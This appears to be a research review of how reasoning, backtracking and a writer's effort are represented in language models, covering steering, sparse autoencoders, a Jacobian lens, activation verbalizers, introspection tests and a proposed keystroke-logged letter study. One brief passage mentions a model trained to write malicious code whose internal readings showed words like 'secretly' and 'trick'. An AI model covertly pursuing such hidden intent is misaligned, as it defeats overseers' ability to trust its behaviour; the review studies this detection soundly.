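Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on this reasoning and calculated a direction from each model's layer 10 activations. They took these from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

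The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues added each of them to both models and measured how many of the words in the output were "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the direction | Effect on the base model | Effect on the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The base model's direction worked about as well in the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own direction. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that post-training gave it a new use. When the base model processes these reasoning chains, whatever it represents is about text that another model wrote. In the reasoning model, the same direction affects what the model does next.

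The direction doesn't seem to work just by raising the score of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that converts activations into token scores, and at layer 10 it did not significantly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". The direction also increased backtracking more than several other interventions, including directions for deduction and for setting up a problem.

One of those interventions, random noise, also had some effect. The outputs produced with noise seemed coherent and contained more backtracking than usual. Perhaps the reasoning model has learned to backtrack when its activations are unusual for any reason. If so, a direction could trigger backtracking without representing doubt.

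The similarity of 0.74 is also weaker evidence than it looks, and weaker than the steering result. The reasoning model began as a copy of the base model and both processed the same text, so many directions calculated this way would be similar in the two models, whether or not they had anything to do with backtracking.

The direction is a poor indicator of backtracking. It is present throughout much of the reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is there. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking. They studied only one pair of models, and they measured backtracking by counting particular words, so they would miss a base model that changed course by writing "no, that can't be right".

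### A base model steered by its successor

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason by steering them. They first sorted 430,122 sentences of model reasoning into categories, using a small sparse autoencoder on each reasoning model's activations. Between 10 and 20 categories described the reasoning fairly well. Another language model gave the categories titles such as "Self-Checking" and "Arithmetic Computation".

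They then built a hybrid of two models. The base model writes the solution, while the reasoning model processes each token and its activations indicate which category of step should come next. The researchers add a vector for that category to the base model's activations. They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, this is (84.4 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4), or 91 percent. The figures in the table are percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and come from the October 2025 version of the paper.

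| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

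Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 12 percent of the tokens in the best case and left the base model's weights unchanged. They conclude that pretraining supplies most of the reasoning mechanisms and that later training mainly teaches a model when to use them.

The paper's own controls make timing look less important. Besides the category vectors, the hybrid uses a general vector, trained on random samples of reasoning to capture its common features, such as writing in the first person. With this vector alone, the best hybrid scored 76.8 percent, closing 58 percent of the gap. With the category chosen at random for each token, it scored 77.8 percent. Choosing the right category at the right time therefore added 6.6 points out of a gap of 23. Some of that gain may be noise, since Qwen2.5-32B without steering scored 59.4 percent in one comparison and 63.4 percent in the other.

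### What the vectors and the reasoning model supply

Venhoff and colleagues optimized each steering vector to make the base model more likely to produce sentences that the reasoning model had written, rather than extracting it from the base model's ordinary activations. They trained the vectors on the sentences in each category to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. Such a vector might activate an ability the base model already has, but it might also push the model toward phrases it would otherwise rarely write.

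The reasoning model also helped to choose the words. At each steered token, the October version tried several steering strengths (six for the 32-billion-parameter models) and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. If one strength led to a wrong digit and another to the right one, the reasoning model's probabilities could select the right one. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to select suitable words for hundreds of different problems. That is convincing about the vectors, but it leaves out the information that the reasoning model adds when its probabilities decide which token to keep.

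The smaller models scored higher with more steering strengths and more ways to apply the vectors. The hybrid based on Qwen2.5-14B rose from 69.4 to 74.6 percent on MATH500, and the one based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 54.6 to 63.4 percent on GSM8K. The wider search also included gentler steering, so the reasoning model's extra choices may not fully explain the gains.

A revised version of the paper, from 2026, instead sets the strength with a small trained network. The researchers trained this network and the vectors together, on the reasoning model's actual next tokens at positions where the base model would have chosen a different one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 15 vectors contain about 61,000 numbers and the network's first layer alone has about 2.1 million weights, a tiny fraction of the model's 8 billion parameters. The network can only scale a fixed vector for each category, so it has little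 room for mathematical knowledge, and most of the mathematics in a successful hybrid must come from the base model. But the vectors and the network could well supply the writing habits that the question about deliberation concerns.

The revision's result is also less general. Hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11 percent for distilled ones. The 76 percent is hard to interpret because the prompts differed. The base models and hybrids received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Giving the base models the same instruction might have closed some of the gap without any steering.

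### Whether the two findings conflict

Ward and colleagues could not make a base model backtrack by steering it, while Venhoff and colleagues claim that steered base models can carry out each kind of reasoning step. These findings barely conflict for the pair of Llama models both groups studied. The October hybrid closed 56 percent of that pair's gap on the easy problems of GSM8K but only 3.5 percent on MATH500, and the revised hybrid closed almost none of it.

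The two groups also measured different things. Accuracy can rise without any backtracking, for example if steering makes a model set out its calculations in order. In the revised Llama hybrid, steering most often triggered restating the question and doing calculations, although "Self-Checking" was an available category. For three of the reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, none of the categories concerns backtracking or uncertainty. The results for these three models are evidence about working through a problem in an orderly way, which is only part of deliberation.

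One example from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, is suggestive. When steered with vectors from a model trained by reinforcement learning, it first estimated the answer to a problem as 1. It then wrote that this seemed too low, tried particular values and reached the correct answer, 17. Without steering, it got the problem wrong. A single example can't show how often steering produces such a correction.

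The way the groups obtained their vectors also matters. Ward and colleagues' direction is a difference between average activations. It describes how activations differ before backtracking, but adding it may not cause backtracking effectively. Kwon found the same problem when steering with averages. A vector optimized to produce self-checking might succeed in Llama-3.1-8B where theirs failed. To test this, researchers could add such a vector to that model and count how often the model abandons a wrong approach, rather than how often it writes "wait".

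Base models sometimes reconsider without steering. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports unprompted self-reflection in about 0.6 percent of cases on MATH500, and finds that the models' hidden states distinguish reflective from non-reflective passages even though the models rarely write reflective ones. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models throughout pretraining by giving them reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and checking whether they could still solve the problem. In one example, researchers added "Wait," after a base model's own mistaken reasoning, and the model recognised the error and corrected it.

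This fits Ward and colleagues' result if their base model lacked a link from its internal signal to the decision to stop and reconsider. It also agrees with part of Venhoff and colleagues' claim about learning when to use an ability. But base models differ in how much they already deliberate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes work by Gandhi and colleagues in which base models that naturally checked their work and backtracked improved through reinforcement learning, while models that didn't do this gained little from the same training.

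The type of later training probably matters too. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that distillation and similar training create many new attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while a common form of reinforcement learning activates far fewer. That would help explain why the revised hybrids did so much worse with distilled models. The survey also cites a finding that base models, given enough attempts, solve as many problems as models trained by reinforcement learning, but another study found that models trained this way produced solutions the base model never did. So the survey's summary that base models "inherently possess these abilities" is too broad, at least for backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B.

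### Tracing a concept to the training data

Even a perfect match between a base model and its successor would show only that the representation existed by the end of pretraining, not that the model had learned it from text in which people deliberate. People do change their minds in writing, for example when someone working through a proof on a forum adds that the third line is wrong. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) asserts that pretraining data contain backtracking and self-correction, though less often than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether those passages caused models to do the same.

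The pretraining data may also contain reasoning written by models. Websites publish chatbot answers, and developers can add generated solutions to a pretraining corpus. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out before DeepSeek-R1, so they could not have learned from its reasoning, but they might have learned from reasoning by earlier models. A base model could then have picked up phrases like "let me check this" from other models' text, and only indirectly from human deliberation.

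A backtracking direction could also have other origins. Characters in novels interrupt each other, and speakers in interview transcripts correct themselves. A model might learn a general signal that the text is about to change course, which would help it predict all these kinds of writing. Later training could connect that signal to backtracking in mathematics, even if the model never learned anything specific to weighing alternatives.

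The direct test is to pretrain one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without model-written reasoning, then look for the backtracking direction in both. If the second model still had the direction, researchers could also remove passages in which people reconsider, and compare the result with removing an equal amount of other text on the same topics. They would then have to give all the models the same later training and repeat the steering. The filtering would be difficult, because people often change their minds without using a telltale word, and model-written text is hard to recognise.

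A brief search found no study that had done this with pretraining data. The closest was an experiment in *OpenThoughts* (2025), which removed phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from the reasoning used to fine-tune a model. The paper concludes that self-reflection and long reasoning are essential to the resulting models' performance. The experiment left the pretraining data unchanged, so its result concerns only what a model gains from such phrases during later training.

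## Finding concepts without labels, and reading activations as language

Almost every direction discussed so far came from labels that researchers chose. A probe trained on careful and hasty letters finds whatever best separates those letters. If the model distinguishes between complaints mainly by how likely the writer seems to go to court, the probe won't reveal that. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels, are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. They might show, for example, that a model has a single concept, "polished", where a researcher expected separate ones for care and skill.

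### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 of them on Google's Gemma 2 models. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

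x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The function σ replaces every strength below a learned threshold with zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the price of each one.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the list contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also twice the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the version that uses two directions and 0.1 for the version that uses one, so training favours the second version. In the same way, if careful complaints are common, one feature for "careful complaint" may incur a smaller penalty than separate features for care and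 for complaining. The features therefore depend partly on which combinations are frequent in the training text, and they need not match the concepts a person would choose.

Training also leaves the features unnamed. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. This description can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 but had been automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

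### Two public features for effort

Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features, lists one for effort in Gemma-2-2B and another in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama feature comes from the collection that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released in *Llama Scope*. Both models are base models.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 2 of 26 | 19 of 32 |
| Automatic label | References to effort, or to how much effort an activity takes | Expressions of commitment and effort |
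| Some of the tokens it promotes | effort, Effort, controversy, endorsement, chef, sweat | effort, maximal, maximum, 努力, 拼, hard, intensity |
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.070% | 0.157% |

The promoted tokens are those whose scores rise most when the feature's direction goes straight into the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores. For the Gemma feature, the top four are all forms of "effort", with or without a capital letter or a space in front. At such an early layer, the feature looks like a detector for one word. "Controversy" and "chef" may be noise, because the calculation skips nearly all the later layers.

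The Llama feature seems broader. 努力 means "effort" or "to work hard", and 拼 can mean "to go all out", so the feature isn't tied to English spelling. Given "maximum" and "intensity", it could concern either exertion or doing anything to the greatest possible degree.

Promoted tokens can't settle either case, because they show what a feature makes the model more likely to write, not what makes the feature active. A feature that was active only after stock phrases such as "they put in" might promote "maximum" and "hard" as well, since "maximum effort" and "hard work" often follow. The Gemma feature might also be active on "toil" and "exertion", which would make it more than a detector for one word. To find out, researchers would have to run the models on texts for which the possible interpretations give different predictions:

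| Text | Active if it detects the word "effort"? | Active if it detects effort described in the text? | Active if it means "as much as possible"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Effort" has six letters. | Yes | No | No |
| Anna rewrote the letter four times. | No | Yes | No |
| The maximum load is 200 kilograms. | No | No | Yes |
| 她学习很努力。 ("She studies hard.") | No | Yes | No |
| The customer's letter about her washing machine | No | No | No |

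Each row would need many examples. None of the three interpretations predicts activity on the customer's letter, which never mentions the trouble she took. A feature that represents the writer's own care would have to be active on that letter and much less active on a careless version of it.

### Features that detect "Let's break down"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran tests of this kind on features for reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of those tokens into web text that contained no reasoning.

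Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, 23 to 66 percent showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Many features passed this test, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them further. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It succeeded often enough that Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

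The test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples to each feature. Testing a few features that everyone accepts as genuine would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model's reasoning may be spread over many features, which testing features one at a time would miss.

They offer an explanation for why telling phrases dominate, based on an older kind of penalty, which depends on the total strength of the active features instead of their number. If the directions are at right angles, this penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose a word such as "wait" contributes a strength of 1 along one direction, and the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts are equally large, because 100 × 0.1² = 1². With λ = 0.4, the strength for the word falls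 to 0.8 and the other 100 strengths fall to zero.

A writer's care could easily be missed in this way because, unlike the word "effort", it looks different from one text to the next. One careful letter has exact dates, another has a well-chosen example, and a third has no spelling mistakes.

### Features compared with simple probes

Sparse autoencoders might still make better probes, since a few meaningful features could be easier to learn from than thousands of numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, training a logistic probe for each task on the features that differed most between the two classes. They then asked whether a researcher who chose the best method on validation data would do better with these probes among the options.

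With plenty of training data, such a researcher would choose the feature probes for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average. The feature probes didn't help with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either, and they often did worse than ordinary probes on new kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The Llama effort feature could have the same weakness, even though it promotes Chinese tokens.

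*Position* attributes such results to the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of activations, which leaves less information for a probe on its features. For steering, *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

Features can help researchers notice things they weren't looking for. In a collection of human and AI texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, an ordinary probe revealed the same flaw in the collection when they ran it on other text and looked at where it scored highest.

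The list of features may also leave out much of what the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all very frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. A concept that rarely matters to the text could therefore be missing from the list even if the model has it.

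Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while fixing parts of them at random values or keeping them close to where they started. These did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on standard measures, including how easily a language model could interpret the features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). One version kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This restriction is loose, because the direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Some of these autoencoders could therefore have learned a good deal, but the standard measures can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

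### A vector for every word in the vocabulary

The Jacobian lens takes its names from the model's own vocabulary. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The method measures how a tiny change to an activation h at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

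J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

The matrix U converts final activations into token scores. Each row of the product UJ is the vector v for one token, and v·h roughly measures how strongly the activation h pushes the model toward writing that token, now or later. A linear probe's score has the same form, so the lens provides a probe for every token without labelled examples. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are specific to one context.

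Researchers ran several tests for concepts that a model holds but doesn't say. One prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" had a high score in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the answer for the swapped-in concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

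Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the exchange worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the vector for "8".

The lens picks up only a small part of what the activations contain. For a typical concept, a few lens vectors could account for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the concept's full vector, but this part had most of the influence on what the model reported. For example, when the model had to think of a sport and name it, swapping this part for another sport's brought that sport into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was swapped.

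A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. The model predicted an adjective where a passage called for one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked what part of speech came next. In another test, "Spanish" did appear in the lens when the model read a Spanish passage. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named a different author, Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

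A model might similarly use an estimate of the customer's care to predict her spelling without "careful" or "hasty" appearing in the lens, so the absence of both words would be weak evidence that the model had no such estimate. Asking the model how much care she had taken might make one of the words appear, but perhaps only because of the question, as with Chi and colleagues' essay probes.

Some of the lens's readings seem to be about the model itself. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", marking its progress. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words look like signs of an intention, but the researchers already knew how the model would behave.

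Anthropic asked for an independent review, published as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives some access to it, but expects many false positives. The lens also covers only concepts with a single token, so it has no vector for "went over the letter before posting it". The reviewer is less convinced by experiments that remove a concept and then let the model write at length. For example, removing "fake" makes the model less likely to write that a scenario is fake, and the text it writes affects what it does next.

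The reviewer's team reproduced some of the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, including those on translation. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team made a mistake. For questions like the one about the spider, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, so the team didn't reproduce the evidence for a hidden intermediate step. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy.

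The team also found tokens that seemed closer to deliberation, such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"), when they applied the lens to puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against these Chinese tokens made Qwen recognise fewer puns and poems. The team calls the finding preliminary because steering can also interfere with a model in other ways. The review concludes that the lens is good for generating hypotheses but weaker for confirming them.

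### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's usual vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new activation. Training reduces the average of

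‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to produce summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text each activation came from. This alone let the pair reconstruct 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. Full training raised the figure to between 60 and 80 percent.

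The formula doesn't reward a description for being true. If the text is about a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. The wrong name could still help the reconstructor, because it is associated with the right country and century. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to be right about the theme even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens.

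Concepts that account for little of the variation in an activation are a particular problem. If care accounted for 1 percent, leaving it out would lower the verbalizer's reconstruction score by only about 1 percentage point, so training would do little to make the verbalizer describe care correctly. The lens experiments suggest that a small part of an activation can still have a large effect on what a model reports.

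The verbalizer is also a capable language model and can make its own inferences. From an activation that encodes an order number and two dates, it might write that a meticulous customer is complaining, because such phrases often occur together. The word "meticulous" might even help the reconstructor. The verbalizer would then have inferred the customer's character, and the original model might never have done so.

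One way to check a description is to edit it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd wording. Changing only "meticulous" to "hurried" in a description of the customer's letter would test whether the care attributed to her affects what the model writes next.

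Descriptions have also led to findings that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The model had apparently inferred the user's native language, wrongly, from cues in the text. The faulty examples explain why the model changed language, but they don't prove that the rest of the description was accurate.

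### Asking the model what it notices

Asking a model about its own states would be simpler, but models are trained on many accounts of people describing theirs and can produce similar ones that don't depend on anything internal. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by adding a known concept to its activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

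At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from what it had just written. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one, although a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 percent is compatible with that result.

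A correct report is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose the chance of an injection is 50 percent, and a model detects one in five injections and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection falls only to 44 percent (0.8/1.8).

Later training strongly affects these rates. Some versions of the same models, trained to refuse less, often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Base models also had many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Production models might have few false alarms partly because their training makes them less likely to claim unusual experiences. Injecting the vectors did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions, which reduces the worry that they make models say yes to everything.

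Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, the rest of its report can be made up. Opus 4.1 correctly linked one injected vector to shouting, but added that it was "overly intense", which the experiment could not verify. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

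Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intention directly. He asked the model what word came to mind on reading a sentence, forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into its activations before the forced reply, it more often replied that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced reply did not have a similar effect.

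So the model's answer depended partly on its activations from before it spoke, and wasn't only a guess from the text. But the same experiment shows that researchers can make the model falsely report an intention and explain it. At most, the report is evidence of a plan to say a word, not of the purpose of saying it.

Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a self-report as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also internally recognise the state, so that the report is more than an impulse to say a certain word. He does not demonstrate this last condition directly.

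For a report of effort, the condition about earlier output is the hardest to meet. A model that has written pages of working can base its claim to have worked hard on their length, which any reader can also see, so the claim may tell us nothing new. A better test would be to ask the model, before it writes any working, how much a problem will need, and compare its forecasts with the number of tokens it writes. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than predictions from the problem's wording. To test for causal dependence, researchers could ask for a forecast while steering the model with the direction that Sheng and colleagues used to lengthen reasoning. The forecast should rise, while the model's estimate of how long a person would need should stay about the same.

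A model's report of its intentions would need similar checks. The model should label words it generated as intended and words that researchers inserted as unintended, even when the inserted words are plausible. If it gives a reason for a choice, changing the internal state that the reason refers to should change the choice.

Not all of Lindsey's conditions apply when a model says that the customer put effort into her letter, because that claim is about her rather than about the model itself. The model can base the claim on the text, but we would still need a record of how she wrote the letter to check it.

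## A worked test for whether a model detects a writer's effort

A search found no published probe of how much effort human writers put into a text. One obstacle is that such a probe needs texts labeled by effort, and few collections record how people wrote the texts. The example below uses letters of complaint and invented results to show how a researcher could run such a test.

### Where the labels could come from

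The easiest method is to ask readers which letters took effort, but they may judge by how polished a letter is. Suppose half the letters are polished, and polish is unrelated to the time spent writing. Readers say "effort" for 80 percent of the polished letters and 20 percent of the others. A probe that detects only polish will agree with the readers on 80 percent of the letters, but it will be right about the time spent for only 50 percent of them, which is chance.

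Readers rely on misleading cues. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), two groups of writers had access to the same chatbots, but the researchers warned one group that detection software would check their texts. Judges then chose the texts that seemed more human, and their choices followed cues other than whether the writer had used AI.

Keystroke logs are better evidence, because they record what the writer did. *IRIS* (2026) describes a tool that uses rules to divide a log into stages of writing. A long pause before a burst of typing counts as planning, fast typing with few pauses counts as putting ideas into words, and a stretch with more than three deletions counts as reviewing. These rules can't distinguish a pause for planning from an interruption. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) also warns that keystrokes alone are hard to connect to what the writer was thinking.

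Revision histories, such as the saved versions of a shared document, are easier to get for text that already exists. But they don't show what the writer worked out in her head or corrected between saves, and a long history may only mean that she was indecisive.

Random assignment is the best source of effort labels. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each writer gets 10 or 40 minutes for a letter, so skilled and unskilled writers are equally likely to get the longer time. Apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of letters must then result from the time limit. If the labels come from guesses or logs instead, a letter may be labeled "effort" because its writer is skilled or types slowly.

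A time limit also has drawbacks. It controls only the opportunity for effort, so someone with 40 minutes may stop trying after five. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* points out that such limits disrupt the way people would naturally write. Rushed letters may also end abruptly, which a probe could easily detect. A second experiment could help by giving everyone 40 minutes and offering a random half a bonus for a good letter. A probe trained to distinguish letters by time limit, then tested on whether it can distinguish them by bonus offer, would gain little from detecting abrupt endings.

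Text about hard work is the wrong data for training the probe, however many examples there are, because the effort it describes is the characters' rather than the writer's. The ambition in the passages that Abdelwahab and colleagues used also belongs to the characters. Such text is still useful for checking a finished probe, whose score shouldn't rise sharply on a sentence like "I spent three weekends looking for the receipt".

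### What a keystroke corpus records

*The KLiCKe Corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) describes a public collection of 4,992 argumentative essays with logs of how people typed them. The writers were adults in the United States, hired in 2022 through an online marketplace for small jobs. For each key press, the logs give the press and release times in milliseconds, the pause since the previous press, the cursor position and the exact change to the text. Anyone can use them to reconstruct an essay as it stood at any moment, including passages the writer later deleted. The corpus also contains a quality score from 1 to 6 for each essay, based on at least two trained raters, and each writer's results on typing and vocabulary tests.

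The dataset has no label for assigned effort. All the writers received the same pay, had the same 30 minutes, and couldn't submit early. Only the topic was random. The time from first keystroke to last change averaged 26 minutes, with a standard deviation of less than 6 minutes, so this measure barely distinguishes most of the writers.

The essays also illustrate why pauses and deletions would make poor labels. In a sample of 400, writers who paused for longer or deleted a larger share of their text tended to get lower scores, even after Tian and colleagues controlled for typing speed and vocabulary. Those two skills accounted for about three-quarters of what their regression explained. A probe trained to predict long pauses might therefore detect a small vocabulary. Labels based on revision can also fail because writers may rarely go back to change their text. In the *GENIUS Keylog Corpus*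 (2026), which contains 259 essays by German high school students, 96 percent of the students wrote straight through.

To test for effort, the researcher would have to collect new letters, but could log keystrokes in the same way to check that people used their time and typed their own text. About 32 percent of the essays submitted for KLiCKe were plagiarised, even before ChatGPT was released.

### Crossing effort with quality

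A measure can look valid when it is tracking something that varies with its target. Amin and colleagues examined a score for human contribution that had agreed with 96 percent of people's judgments about pairs of texts. In those pairs, the prompts that contributed more to an article also contained more information. To separate the two, they took prompts that supplied only a title and added eight random codes for the model to copy. The codes contributed nothing to the article but raised the score by 20 points, more than the 17-point increase from supplying a summary instead of a title.

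Effort and quality also tend to go together, so the researcher needs hasty and unhurried letters at each level of quality. Having raters score all the letters and then picking equal numbers for each combination can undo the random assignment. Suppose that only skilled writers can produce a good letter in 10 minutes, while skilled and ordinary writers can both do it in 40. Among the good letters, all the hasty ones come from skilled writers, but perhaps half of the unhurried ones do. A probe could then label every letter by a skilled writer "hasty" and every other letter "unhurried". It would be right about all the hasty letters and half of the unhurried ones, for an accuracy of 75 percent, without detecting effort.

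Comparing two letters by the same writer avoids this problem. The researcher prepares eight situations, such as a leaking washing machine and a cancelled flight, and groups them into four pairs. Each writer gets one pair and writes a letter of about 150 words for each situation, one in 10 minutes and the other in 40. KLiCKe's writers averaged roughly 130 keystrokes a minute, so 10 minutes is enough to write 150 words but leaves little time to improve them. Coin tosses decide which situation gets 40 minutes and which letter is written first. A sheet of dates, names and order numbers gives everyone the same material.

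Raters who don't know the time limits then score the letters. The researcher keeps only writers whose two letters got the same score and differ in length by less than 10 percent, and continues until there are 100 writers for each pair of situations, half with two low-scoring letters and half with two high-scoring ones. Within each pair of situations, each one must also have the longer time equally often. This gives 800 letters:

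| | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | 200 | 200 |
| High-scoring | 200 | 200 |

Each writer appears once in each column, so differences in skill between writers can't explain a difference between the columns. But the design leaves out everyone whose letter scored better with more time, and their effort may be the easiest to see.

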